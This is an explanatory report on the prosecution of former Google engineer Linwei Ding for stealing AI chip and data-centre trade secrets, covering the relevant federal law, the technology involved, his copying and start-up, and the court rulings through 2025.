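# The Senate testimony on Linwei Ding and the theft of Google's AI secrets

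## What the Senate was told, and the law and technology behind it

On 23 April 2026 Fox News reported, in *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*, that former CIA officer Tom Lyons had told the US Senate Judiciary Committee the day before about a Google engineer who stole AI secrets for China and then used the technology to build a company. Lyons had worked on Chinese economic espionage in government and business for more than 20 years. The engineer was Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google in 2019. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the announcement of the verdict by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, said the thefts were for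 China's benefit, so the phrase "for China" matched the jury's findings on the day of the hearing.

The testimony's description of Ding no longer matches the court's judgment. On 20 August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, let the convictions for trade-secret theft stand but acquitted Ding of economic espionage. Reuters reported that he found insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage convictions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction for theft, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

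### Trade secrets and the two federal crimes

A company that invents something can publish it in a patent and receive a temporary monopoly, or it can keep the invention secret. If it chooses secrecy, a rival who independently makes the same discovery may use it freely, but the law does punish taking the secret by theft or deceit.

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), the section of federal criminal law that defines the terms for these offences, almost any business, scientific or engineering information can be a trade secret, whether it is on paper, on a disk or in someone's memory. It qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has actual or potential economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Proper means include reverse engineering, or taking a product apart to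 learn how it works. A competitor who buys a chip and studies it under a microscope has therefore not stolen a trade secret, but an employee who copies the drawings may have committed a federal crime.

Prosecutors usually prove the reasonable measures by pointing to locks, logs and contracts. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which replaced an earlier set of charges against Ding, alleged that Google posted guards, logged file transfers from its network and limited the most sensitive documents to employees whose jobs concerned them. Every employee also signed an agreement to hold confidential information "in strict confidence". Such measures do not have to be perfect. If they did, no one could be guilty of stealing a trade secret, because a successful theft would show that the information had never been one.

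Congress created both of the crimes in Ding's case in 1996. The comparison below draws on their text in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* and on two model jury instructions, the Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)* and *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and trial judges can use its instructions to explain each crime to a jury. The $250,000 fine comes from Reuters, because § 1832 itself refers only to the general federal limits.

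| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly taking or copying a trade secret without authorisation, or possessing one while knowing that someone stole it | The same |
| Benefit | Defendant intends an economic benefit to anyone other than the owner | Defendant intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent |
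| Injury to the owner | Defendant intends or knows that the offence will injure the owner | No such requirement |
| Commerce | Secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for it | No such requirement |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine per count, individual | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Maximum fine, organisation | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

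*Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, in The Next Web, describes benefit to the Chinese government as the only difference between the two sets of charges. That was true in Ding's case. Prosecutors divided the documents into seven categories and charged each category twice, once under each statute, for conduct between June 2022 and April 2023. A juror who had already found every element of theft had only to decide whether Ding intended or knew that a foreign government, or a body or person acting for one, would benefit. The statutes themselves differ more, because § 1831 also drops the requirements about commerce and injury.

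In that element, a foreign instrumentality is any organisation, including a company, that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A foreign agent is an officer, employee, proxy or other representative of a foreign government. A private company is not an instrumentality of the Chinese state merely because its office is in Shanghai.

"Benefit" is a broader term. The Ninth Circuit's comment on § 1831 refers to "any manner of benefit", so a military advantage would count as well as money, whereas § 1832 requires an economic benefit. But the comment also limits the instruction to cases with evidence of intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsors or coordinates. Prosecutors can therefore cite it to support a broad reading of the crime, and defence lawyers a narrow one.

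The same act of copying can be a different crime depending on who the defendant intends or knows will benefit. Suppose an engineer at a chip company copies the design of an unreleased processor to take to a privately owned rival abroad, which has promised her a senior post. She knows that her employer will lose customers as a result. This is theft of trade secrets, with a maximum sentence of 10 years. It is not economic espionage, even though the rival is foreign. Now suppose she copies the same files for a research institute that is funded by a foreign ministry and whose director the ministry appoints. The institute is a foreign instrumentality, so the crime is economic espionage and the maximum rises to 15 years. She does not need to take orders from that government or sympathise with it, because knowing that the institute will benefit is enough. If she also intends the institute to profit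 commercially, prosecutors can charge her with both crimes.

The difficult cases lie in between. Our engineer might take the design to her own private start-up and hope to sell to state bodies one day. A court would then have to decide whether that hope amounts to an intention to benefit the government, and whether she already had it when she copied the files. Ding's espionage counts raised questions like these.

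For both crimes, the U.S. Code punishes taking, copying or knowingly possessing the secret with the required state of mind, whether or not anyone else receives it or it leads to a product. This matters for the claim that reached the Senate, because a conviction under § 1832 establishes that Ding stole trade secrets and intended someone other than Google to profit, but not that he built a company's technology out of them.

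### What an AI data centre contains

The documents described the systems Google uses to train and run AI models. A model acquires its abilities during training, when computers process an enormous volume of text, code, images and other data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Most of the arithmetic is multiplication and addition, but there is far too much of it for one chip, so developers divide it among thousands. Google trains its own models, such as Gemini, this way and leases part of its data centres to other companies for theirs.

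The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer is good at many kinds of task. A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs many similar calculations at the same time. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images on screens, but the same ability makes them suitable for AI. Google buys its GPUs from another company. According to the Department of Justice, Google designs the machine that holds several GPUs and the system that connects thousands of GPUs and supplies them with power and cooling.

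A Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is Google's own chip for the same work. Prosecutors listed four main components:

- the TensorCore, which does most of the processing;
- the BarnaCore or SparseCore, for sparse computation, meaning calculations in which most of the values are zero;
- an interface to high-bandwidth memory, through which the chip reaches its data;
- the inter-chip interconnect, a Google technology through which TPUs communicate with one another.

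Google mounts several TPUs in a machine and several machines in a rack, then links the racks into a supercomputer.

A network card connects a computer to other computers. Google's version is a SmartNIC, a card that also takes over networking work the server's CPU would otherwise do. It contains a component Google designed to move large amounts of data across a big network with little delay. In a large training run, the speed of data transfer determines how much of the expensive hardware is doing useful work, because chips must exchange results after each step before the next can begin. If 10,000 chips spend 60% of their time calculating and 40% waiting for data, they do the work of 6,000 chips that never wait. Halving the waiting time would raise that to 7,500.

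Layers of software do the rest of the coordination needed for the processors to work together. One layer manages the resources inside a single chip, another handles communication between chips, and a third assigns groups of connected chips to particular jobs. The cluster management system, which prosecutors called the "brain" of the data centre, sits above these layers. It ranks the jobs that engineers submit and decides which hardware runs each one. Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, proposed to develop such a system.

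Of the seven categories of trade secret, three concern TPUs and their software, two concern GPU machines and their software, and two concern the SmartNIC.

Customers can rent TPUs through Google Cloud and companies can buy GPUs, but neither comes with the internal specifications or the record of what Google's engineers tried and rejected. A competitor that obtains those documents can save years of research. When a court fines an organisation for stealing a trade secret, the value of the secret includes the research and design costs that the organisation avoided. According to Reuters, some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, which design chips for their own cloud businesses, and to reduce its reliance on Nvidia, the dominant maker of GPUs.

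The two sides at the trial disputed how much the documents would help a competitor. According to the summaries in Law360's *USA v. Ding*, prosecutors questioned a computer science professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to show that the technology was nonpublic and extremely valuable. A technical expert for the defence told the jury that no one could replicate Google's technology from the documents and that they had minimal value to competitors. The guilty verdicts on theft do not fully settle that disagreement. To convict, jurors had to find that the information had some actual or potential value because it was secret, which is much easier to prove than that a rival could use it to rebuild Google's supercomputer.

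The documents are probably more valuable to a Chinese developer than to an American one. US export controls limit China's access to advanced GPUs, and Chinese companies are increasingly looking to domestic chips, as Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) noted. A developer that cannot buy enough of the best processors can connect a larger number of weaker ones, but efficient networking and cluster software then matter more because there are more chips to keep busy. It can also use a domestically designed processor. TPU specifications would interest that processor's designers, though they would still need a factory able to make the chip. How useful the documents could be in China is not evidence of what Ding intended when he copied them.

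### Who decides what in a US criminal case

A serious federal prosecution normally begins with a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears the prosecutors' evidence in private, without the defence taking part, and decides whether it is enough to bring charges. The foreperson of a grand jury signed the superseding indictment against Ding on 4 February 2025. The statements in an indictment remain allegations until a trial jury accepts them or the defendant admits them.

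The trial jury decides the facts and which witnesses to believe. It may convict only if the prosecution has proved every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. Ding's 12 jurors unanimously found him guilty on all 14 counts, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Juries in such cases do not normally explain their verdicts. A guilty verdict on economic espionage shows that the jurors found the foreign-benefit element proved, but not which evidence convinced them.

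The judge rules on what evidence the jury may hear, explains the law to it and, after a conviction, sets the sentence, which can be lower than the statutory maximum. Chhabria gave Ding one year minus one day on seven counts carrying up to 10 years each (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

A federal judge can also set a guilty verdict aside by entering a judgment of acquittal. The judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the government and may not reassess whether witnesses were truthful. The verdict stands if any rational jury could have found each element beyond a reasonable doubt, even if the judge would have voted to acquit. Chhabria used similar terms when he discussed the espionage counts in court, where Courthouse News quoted his doubts about what "a reasonable juror" could conclude. A judge has a separate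 power to order a new trial where the interest of justice requires it, which sends the case to a second jury instead of ending it.

Appeals from Chhabria's court go to the Ninth Circuit. Appeal judges hear no witnesses and review the trial record for legal errors, including a wrong conclusion about what a rational jury could find. They can also rule differently on different parts of a case. In *United States v. Liew*, an earlier economic espionage prosecution over DuPont's method of making a white pigment, Judge Owens wrote for a panel that upheld part of the outcome, reversed or cancelled other parts, and sent the case back to the lower court.

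Prosecutors can appeal against Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts because Judge Chhabria acquitted him after the jury had found him guilty. The US Constitution forbids trying a person twice for the same offence, so a jury's not-guilty verdict is final. But if the Ninth Circuit decides that Chhabria was wrong, it can restore the jury's guilty verdict without a second trial, and Ding would return to the lower court for sentencing on those counts.

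## What Ding took from Google and the company he founded, 2019 to early 2024

Little of what Ding did with Google's documents is in dispute. His lawyer Lora Krsulich told the jury that he had taken notes and had started a business in China, and asked what connected the two, according to the news magazine The Wire China. Ding denies that the documents contained trade secrets, and that he copied them to benefit his company or the Chinese government. The jury rejected his claims about the secrets and the company when it convicted him of theft. Judge Chhabria wrote in June 2026 that prosecutors had offered "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Whether he also meant to benefit the Chinese government depended on the order of events.

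### His job at Google and the offer from Beijing

Ding finished college in Dalian, China, in 2010. He then took a master's degree at the University of Southern California and worked for two American chip-design firms, Marvell Semiconductor and Cadence Design Systems. He signed Google's employment agreement on 20 February 2019 and started work on 13 May. According to the Department of Justice, the agreement barred him from using confidential information for anyone but Google, from keeping copies of it after he left, and from doing outside work in Google's lines of business.

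Ding developed software for Google's data centres, including software that lets GPUs run AI work efficiently, so Google gave him access to internal documents about the hardware, the software that manages it and the AI models that run on it.

From his first day at Google, Ding kept notes in the Notes application on his company MacBook. Some were about work and others were not, such as a summary of a self-help book. Over time he began copying text and screenshots from Moma, Google's confidential internal website, into the same application. His lawyers relied on this habit at trial and described the copied material as personal notes to help him remember what he had learned at Google.

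Ding was looking for other work well before the first upload. In August 2020 he began exchanging messages with a recruiter in China, who put him in touch with six Chinese companies between 2021 and early 2022. Meituan, a delivery company, thought he had too little experience in GPU research and development. Another worried that a Google engineer might not adapt elsewhere because Google had built so much of its infrastructure for itself.

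In April 2022 the recruiter passed Ding an invitation from Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a data security and encryption start-up. Its chairman, Yuan Ye, needed a chief technology officer. The Wire China dates Ding and Yuan's first call to May 2022, the month Ding first uploaded Google documents to his own account. From about 13 June he received emails about a formal offer, with a salary of 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), an annual bonus and company stock. He accepted without Google's knowledge and arranged to start in the autumn.

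In August Yuan sent Ding a screenshot that mentioned Moma and asked whether he would tell Rongshu's software group about it. Ding said it would be better to wait until he was back. Yuan then asked about confidentiality requirements. Ding answered that documents were subject to them, "but knowledge is not", once a person has left the job. The exchange suggests that Ding, who had already copied several hundred documents, understood that copying documents was different from remembering what he had learned at work.

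### The copying, May 2022 to May 2023

To move the documents out of Google, Ding copied text or images from a Google file into the Notes application on his work laptop and exported the note as a PDF. He then uploaded the PDF from Google's network to a folder in his personal Google cloud account.

Google's data loss prevention system was supposed to catch such transfers. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that pasting the material into notes removed contextual information that the monitoring software would rely on, such as who wrote a document and which folder it came from. The software also had to look through the roughly six million uploads and downloads it recorded across the company each day.

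The prosecution said the method was a way to evade detection. Ding had long pasted text into Notes, so that step also fits the defence's account. But a private copy in the cloud is useful mainly to someone who expects to leave Google, and his employment agreement forbade him to keep one.

Ding uploaded the documents in two main batches. On 21 May 2022 he converted 129 notes to PDFs and uploaded them, and he uploaded more in June and July. According to The Wire China, he uploaded nearly 600 documents over those months, 55 of which prosecutors said were trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) places the second batch of trade-secret documents in 2023, around the time Ding and Yuan were setting up a new AI venture. The case concerned 105 documents, so that batch must have contained about 50.

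Between the two batches, Ding was in China from about 29 October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, until 25 March 2023. From December he took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu. In January Yuan wrote to him that it was time to build a team to work towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. By February the two men were discussing a "Plan C" to buy many AI chips, preferably Nvidia's A100 or H100, and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model.

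In March they hired a Chinese consultancy, I&R Capital, to help with fundraising, and Yuan chose the name Zhisuan, or "smart computing", for the project. They sought $5 million to $8 million for a cluster management system. In April they met three well-known investment firms, IDG Capital, Sequoia Capital China and Sinovation Ventures, but none invested. Sinovation said that the presentation left out many technical points and that the firm needed more detail to judge whether the plan was feasible.

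Prosecutors linked these meetings to the copying. Assistant US Attorney Molly Priedeman told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). The timing is good evidence that he had the venture in mind, but weaker evidence that he had the Chinese government in mind, because the known investor meetings of that spring were with investment firms.

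Sources give different dates for the copying. The Department of Justice alleged uploads from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, but the charges cover a shorter period. The seven theft counts and seven espionage counts begin on or about 1 June 2022, except for one theft count that begins on 3 June, and all of them end on 17 April 2023. On that last day, perhaps by coincidence, Rongshu's chief executive told investors that Ding was its chief technology officer. Bloomberg Government's report of the closing arguments gives an "18-month period", which is longer than the indictment supports.

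### How much he copied

Published figures range from 500 files to 14,000 pages, mainly because they count different things. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), filed on 5 March, alleged that Ding had uploaded more than 500 unique files containing confidential information. Eleven months later the superseding indictment alleged more than 1,000, but the account, dates and method were the same, so the government's count had grown while the period of copying had not. By the trial the figure was 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. All three counts can be correct, since the first two were minimums.

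Prosecutors said that 105 of the 1,255 documents contained trade secrets. Those 105 documents ran to 2,425 pages, about 17% of the total. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California counted only these pages when it wrote "more than two thousand pages" in its announcement of the verdict. Bloomberg Government reported from the opening statements that Ding transferred over 14,000 files, but other accounts show that 14,000 is the number of pages.

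Ding copied 1,255 documents, and the theft case concerned 105 of them. Neither number includes another 66 files that he uploaded to a different account in December 2023.

### The seven categories of trade secret

The superseding indictment sorted the trade secrets by the part of the data centre they concerned. The descriptions in the table's second column come from the Department of Justice. The third column gives the most obvious use for each, assuming the documents were complete enough to work from.

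| Category | What the documents contained | What a rival could do with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction sets, protocols and internal specifications for the four main components of the TPU | Design a similar AI chip, including the basic commands it carries out and the way its parts exchange data |
| 2 | Design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems | Work out how to mount and connect thousands of such chips, and what performance to aim for |
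| 3 | Designs for the software that manages each TPU, lets TPUs communicate and assigns them to jobs | Write software that makes a large set of its own AI chips work as one computer |
| 4 | Design, performance and operation of Google's GPU machines and systems | Build a supercomputer from GPUs bought from a supplier |
| 5 | Designs for the software that lets GPUs communicate and assigns them to jobs | Divide a training run among thousands of GPUs and leave fewer of them idle |
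| 6 | Specifications for the data-transfer component of Google's SmartNIC | Design a network card that moves data between machines with little delay |
| 7 | Designs for the SmartNIC's networking software | Operate such cards in an AI cluster or a cloud business |

Prosecutors cited expert testimony that the documents would let someone "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. The defence's technical expert, Steve Novak, doubted that anyone could rebuild even parts of Google's system from the documents. The defence also argued that Google had published some of the information in patents and that more than 160,000 people could open many of the files.

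Categories 4 and 5 are closest to what Zhisuan planned to do. A company that intends to buy Nvidia chips needs to know how to house them, connect them and keep them in use. It has less use for the internal design of a TPU, unless it also wants to develop a chip or help someone else develop one. The U.S. Attorney's Office said the trial evidence showed such plans, including collaboration on custom machine-learning chips with an entity that the Chinese government controlled.

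The original indictment, from March 2024, had four counts. One concerned chip architecture and software design specifications for TPU version 4, and another concerned the same information for version 6. The remaining two covered GPU systems and the cluster management software. Before the trial, prosecutors replaced this indictment with a superseding one that does not name any TPU generation, and the jury convicted Ding on its seven broader categories. A statement that Ding stole the designs of versions 4 and 6 therefore relies on the original charges.

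### Zhisuan and the pitch to MiraclePlus

Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April 2023 and appears to have stopped working with Yuan. Around the same time, he signed up for an information session at MiraclePlus, the Beijing start-up incubator that later invested in Zhisuan. He applied to the incubator's programme on Zhisuan's behalf on or about 30 May.

The date of Zhisuan's founding depends on what counts as founding. The fundraising project was using the name by March 2023. The Department of Justice alleged that by 30 May Ding had founded the company and was acting as its chief executive. The Wire China reports that he incorporated it in October as Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Bloomberg Government's report of the verdict says he founded it in 2022, which is too early by any of these definitions. The charged copying ended about six weeks before the application to MiraclePlus and roughly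 six months before the company legally existed, but Ding was already seeking money for the project while he copied.

Prosecutors said that Ding deceived MiraclePlus as well as Google to get into the programme. MiraclePlus asked for a video of the product as part of the application. On 19 August 2023 Ding uploaded one from his work laptop to his personal account and made it viewable to anyone with the link. A MiraclePlus executive opened it three days later. Prosecutors said it showed Ding explaining technology that Google had built.

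MiraclePlus also asked for professional references. Ding named a Google vice-president of engineering who had never met him, and gave an email address that prosecutors said Ding had created himself. When a MiraclePlus intern emailed to request a conversation, the person using the account offered a phone call instead of a video interview. The next day Ding downloaded voice-changing software. It is unclear whether the call took place, but he joined the programme at the end of August.

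After Zhisuan's incorporation in October, Ding hired two full-time employees and one part-time employee and sought customers and partners, several of them connected to the Chinese state. In early November he reported to the head of MiraclePlus on a meeting with Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai. He wrote that Lingang was willing to invest 10 million yuan alongside MiraclePlus and to supply computing power and projects. The next day he met officials of a government-sponsored development zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan also signed an agreement with a research institute at Southwest University of Science and Technology to apply jointly for national, provincial and municipal projects.

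These contacts came months after the charged uploads. Chhabria dated the evidence that Ding wanted to make money from the Chinese government to September through December 2023, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

Ding's presentations in November drew on Google's reputation and the Chinese government's policies. On or about 17 November he circulated slides that cited a 2017 AI plan from the State Council, China's highest administrative body, and newer government rules on generative AI that encouraged work on chips and software platforms. Potential investors also received the slides. On 20 November he signed an agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for investment.

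He presented the company at MiraclePlus's Demo Day investor conference in Beijing on or about 24 November. According to one slide, fewer than ten people in the world had built or could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of "cards", meaning AI processors, and Ding was one of them. Another slide included the statement "We developed Google's tens-of-thousands of cards compute platform" and a proposal to replicate it, upgrade it and adapt it to conditions in China. On 29 November, Ding sent a Zhisuan WeChat group a company document with much the same proposal: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

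The slides listed three customers at the contract-signing stage, including the university and an industrial park in Chongqing. The prospective customers included Lingang, the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon, a think tank under China's industry ministry and a research institute of China Mobile.

The slides are strong evidence of what Ding offered to build and that he presented Google's platform as the model for it, but weak evidence that he could have built it. He was a mid-level engineer, and a platform of that size takes many people many years to build. Prosecutors themselves told the jury that he had lied to investors about his credentials. Being listed as a prospective customer may mean only that a meeting took place.

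In private, Ding seemed less confident about his position. When a colleague asked whether he found three points in the pitch amazing, he replied that he would not dare return to the United States for some time.

### The talent programme and the December download

Around December 2023, Ding prepared an application to a talent programme in Shanghai. The Wire China dates the application to around the start of the month and reports that the city's Xuhui district ran the programme. Such programmes offer salaries, research funds or laboratory space to people who bring expertise from abroad. Ding wrote that he planned to set up a platform in Shanghai for training large models, and that it would help China reach computing capabilities "on par with the international level". A Zhisuan memo of 14 December described plans to sell services to Chinese state-controlled entities, including government agencies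 and universities.

The application is the most direct statement of an aim to help China. It does not mention handing over Google's files, and it came more than seven months after the last charged upload.

Also in December, Ding downloaded the trade secrets from his cloud account to his personal computer. The U.S. Attorney's Office said he did this less than two weeks before he resigned. He sent his resignation on 26 December, so the download happened on 13 December or later, after Demo Day and, if The Wire China's dating is right, after the talent application. Whether the download was a new theft or only moved files he had already stolen became a central question after the verdict.

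### How Google found out

Google first noticed a smaller upload of 66 files, which Ding made from its network to a second personal account on or about 2 December, while he was in China. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, and the security team suspected that he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues.

On 8 December a Google investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned Ding by video at 9 a.m. in California, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding appeared slightly dishevelled. Ding said that he had taken the files as evidence of his work and that he was not looking for another job. He then signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all his copies of non-public Google information, and Fuller closed the case. Ding had not told him about the earlier uploads, Rongshu or Zhisuan, and the PDFs were still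 in his first cloud account. He downloaded them to his personal computer at least five days after he signed.

Google also failed to notice that he was abroad. The Department of Justice described an automatic "Impossible Location Signal" that was supposed to alert the security team when an employee's badge and network address were in different places. Ding had given his badge to an intern, who scanned it at his office on 4, 6 and 8 December, but Google did not flag the mismatch with his laptop's location. The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was raising money for a start-up, and that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google ordered staff back to the office.

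On 14 December Ding booked a one-way flight from San Francisco to Beijing for 7 January 2024. He returned to California later that month and resigned on 26 December, giving 5 January as his last day. Two days after resigning he tried to open several internal documents, but the system blocked his access to some of them.

On the night of 28 December, an outside source whose identity is not public told Google's security staff about Ding's presentation in Beijing. They cut off his access to the internal network about an hour later. At 7:30 the next morning he entered Google's campus with a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. About half an hour later he deleted thousands of exported PDFs from his work laptop, emptied its trash folder and removed the voice-changing program. The company locked the laptop remotely at around 8:30. Google's investigators then searched his network activity records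 and found the uploads that had begun in May 2022.

Google's security staff collected the laptop and his work phone from his home on 4 January, and the company referred the case to the FBI the next day. At about 6 a.m. on 6 January, the day before his flight, 18 police officers and FBI agents arrived at his house with a search warrant and seized his electronic devices. A week later the FBI searched his two cloud accounts and found more than 1,000 confidential files in the first. On 29 December he had deleted only the copies on the laptop.

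Ding told the agents that day that he had taken notes only for his career and had not tried to sell confidential information. The jury never heard these statements. The US District Court for the Northern District of California excluded them in its *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* because the agents had questioned him without the required warning about his rights. It allowed the evidence from his devices because he had given up his passwords voluntarily.

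### What became of the files and the company

Prosecutors offered no evidence at trial that Ding forwarded the alleged trade secrets to anyone, or that he opened the notes after uploading them to his personal account. His lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". Chhabria saw no indication that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in the Chinese government.

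Ding may also have disclosed information without handing over documents. If prosecutors were right about the demonstration video, at least one MiraclePlus executive watched him explain technology that belonged to Google. Ding recorded or uploaded the video four months after the charged period, so it was not one of the 105 documents. The public accounts of the trial do not establish whether the video, or anything he told Yuan and his own employees in conversation, revealed secrets.

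There is no public evidence that Zhisuan had a working product by the time of the FBI search. It had been incorporated for about three months and had two full-time employees, and the video in its application allegedly showed Google's technology instead of its own. Ding had secured an investment agreement and had a list of hoped-for customers. The United States still sanctioned the company in October 2026, along with four other Chinese entities tied to Ding, and *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) linked the sanctions to his conviction. The evidence only partly supports Lyons's statement that Ding used the stolen technology to build a company. Ding built the company around a promise to reproduce Google's platform, but the trial produced no proof that he had begun to do so with the stolen files.

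## From arrest to guilty verdict, March 2024 to January 2026

Federal authorities arrested Ding in Newark, California, on the morning of 6 March 2024, two months after the FBI searched his home there. A grand jury had indicted him the day before on four counts of theft of trade secrets. Attorney General Merrick Garland announced the charges that afternoon at a conference on white-collar crime in San Francisco.

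The officials quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* presented the case as a national security matter, but none accused Ding of trying to help the Chinese state. Ismail Ramsey, then the US attorney for Northern California, said Ding had been "secretly working to enrich himself and two companies" in China. Other officials spoke of Chinese competitors and of companies seeking an edge in AI.

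The department had reason to choose its cases carefully. During Donald Trump's first term it had run the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage. The programme included a series of prosecutions of US academics of Chinese origin, most of which failed. Rights groups criticised it, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022 but promised to pursue such espionage in other ways. According to The Wire China, a seemingly brazen theft of a critical technology from a leading US company was the kind of case the department wanted.

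### From four counts to fourteen

The superseding indictment of 4 February 2025 raised the number of theft counts from four to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage. Part of the increase in theft counts came from dividing the material about TPUs and GPUs more finely. The two categories on the SmartNIC, Google's network card, were new. (Bloomberg Government mistakenly reported during the trial that the first indictment had seven theft counts.)

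The change raised Ding's theoretical maximum sentence from 40 years in prison and $1 million in fines, for four theft counts, to 175 years and $36.75 million, for fourteen counts. Judges usually let sentences for related counts run at the same time, so the increase in the maximum for a single count, from 10 years to 15, mattered more in practice.

To support the espionage counts, prosecutors added three paragraphs under a heading stating that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government and its instrumentalities. They cited:

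- the slides of November 2023 that referred to Chinese government policies on AI;
- his application to the Shanghai talent programme;
- the Zhisuan memo of 14 December 2023 about selling services to state-controlled bodies.

The slides show that Ding knew the government wanted a stronger domestic AI industry and thought this would matter to investors. In the application, he asked a state programme for support and promised a national benefit in return. The memo is more specific and concerns services that Zhisuan hoped to provide to government agencies and universities.

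The Department of Justice did not allege that any Chinese official had asked Ding to take the files or had received any of them. All three items date from at least seven months after 17 April 2023, the last day covered by the charges. To convict him of espionage, a jury would have to use what he wrote much later to infer what he had intended or known when he took the files.

### The motion to dismiss

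Ding asked Judge Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts before trial. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that prosecutors can prove what they allege and decides whether those facts would amount to the crime, without weighing the evidence.

At a hearing on 8 April 2025, Chhabria indicated that he would probably let the counts stand. But he also said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country (Eslinger, 2025, *Ex-Google Engineer Unlikely To Beat AI Trade Secrets Charges*). This was a comment from the bench, not a finding that prosecutors had discriminated against Ding. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googler’s AI Trade Secrets Espionage Charge Centers on Intent* (2025) described him as conflicted over whether Ding's alleged conduct amounted to espionage.

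On 11 June, Chhabria refused to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Engineer Fails to Escape AI Espionage Prosecution* (2025). Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) describes Ding's three arguments for dismissal and the judge's answers.

Ding argued that economic espionage requires a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. The comment on the Ninth Circuit's model instruction gives this reading some support, but Chhabria relied on the text of the statute. He answered that § 1831 contains no such requirement and that the word "espionage" in its title does not add one, so a thief can commit economic espionage on his own initiative.

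Ding also argued that a foreign government cannot benefit from a secret unless someone discloses it, and that he had disclosed nothing. Chhabria held that the crime depends on what the defendant intended or knew, so prosecutors did not have to prove disclosure. He also read "benefit" broadly, citing the two statutes' different wording and a legislative history that mentions reputational, strategic and tactical benefits.

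Ding's last argument was that prosecutors had not alleged enough to show an intent to benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria was more sympathetic to this argument, but he found the Zhisuan memo sufficient because its plan to serve public universities and municipal governments meant providing something directly to state bodies. He was doubtful about the claims that Ding knew of China's AI policies and wanted to advance them. He wrote that it "seems dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, "as opposed to benefiting himself through an opportunity" it was providing.

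He added that a benefit to China as a country would not be enough. This distinction narrows the crime. Almost any successful technology company helps the country where it operates, through jobs, taxes and expertise. If that counted as a benefit to the government, nearly every engineer who stole secrets to start a business abroad would be guilty of economic espionage, and § 1832 would cover little more than thefts for domestic rivals.

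### Disputes over evidence

On 24 June 2025, Chhabria excluded Ding's FBI interview because he found that Ding had been in custody, which required the agents to warn him of his rights. Officers had broken down Ding's door, pointed guns at him and handcuffed him, and agents then questioned him in a car. They held him for more than three hours. The agents told him that he was not under arrest and was "free", and that he was free to travel, while they took his passport. In his order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Chhabria asked "Free to do what?" and concluded that no reasonable person would have felt able to leave.

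In December 2025 the two sides argued over whether Isaac Pflaum, a software litigation specialist at the consultancy Quandary Peak Research, could testify for the defence. Pflaum had concluded that Ding did not steal trade secrets. Prosecutors asked the judge to exclude his testimony, and Pflaum defended his qualifications at a hearing, according to Miller (2025), in *Expert defends finding that Chinese national didn’t steal trade secrets from Google*.

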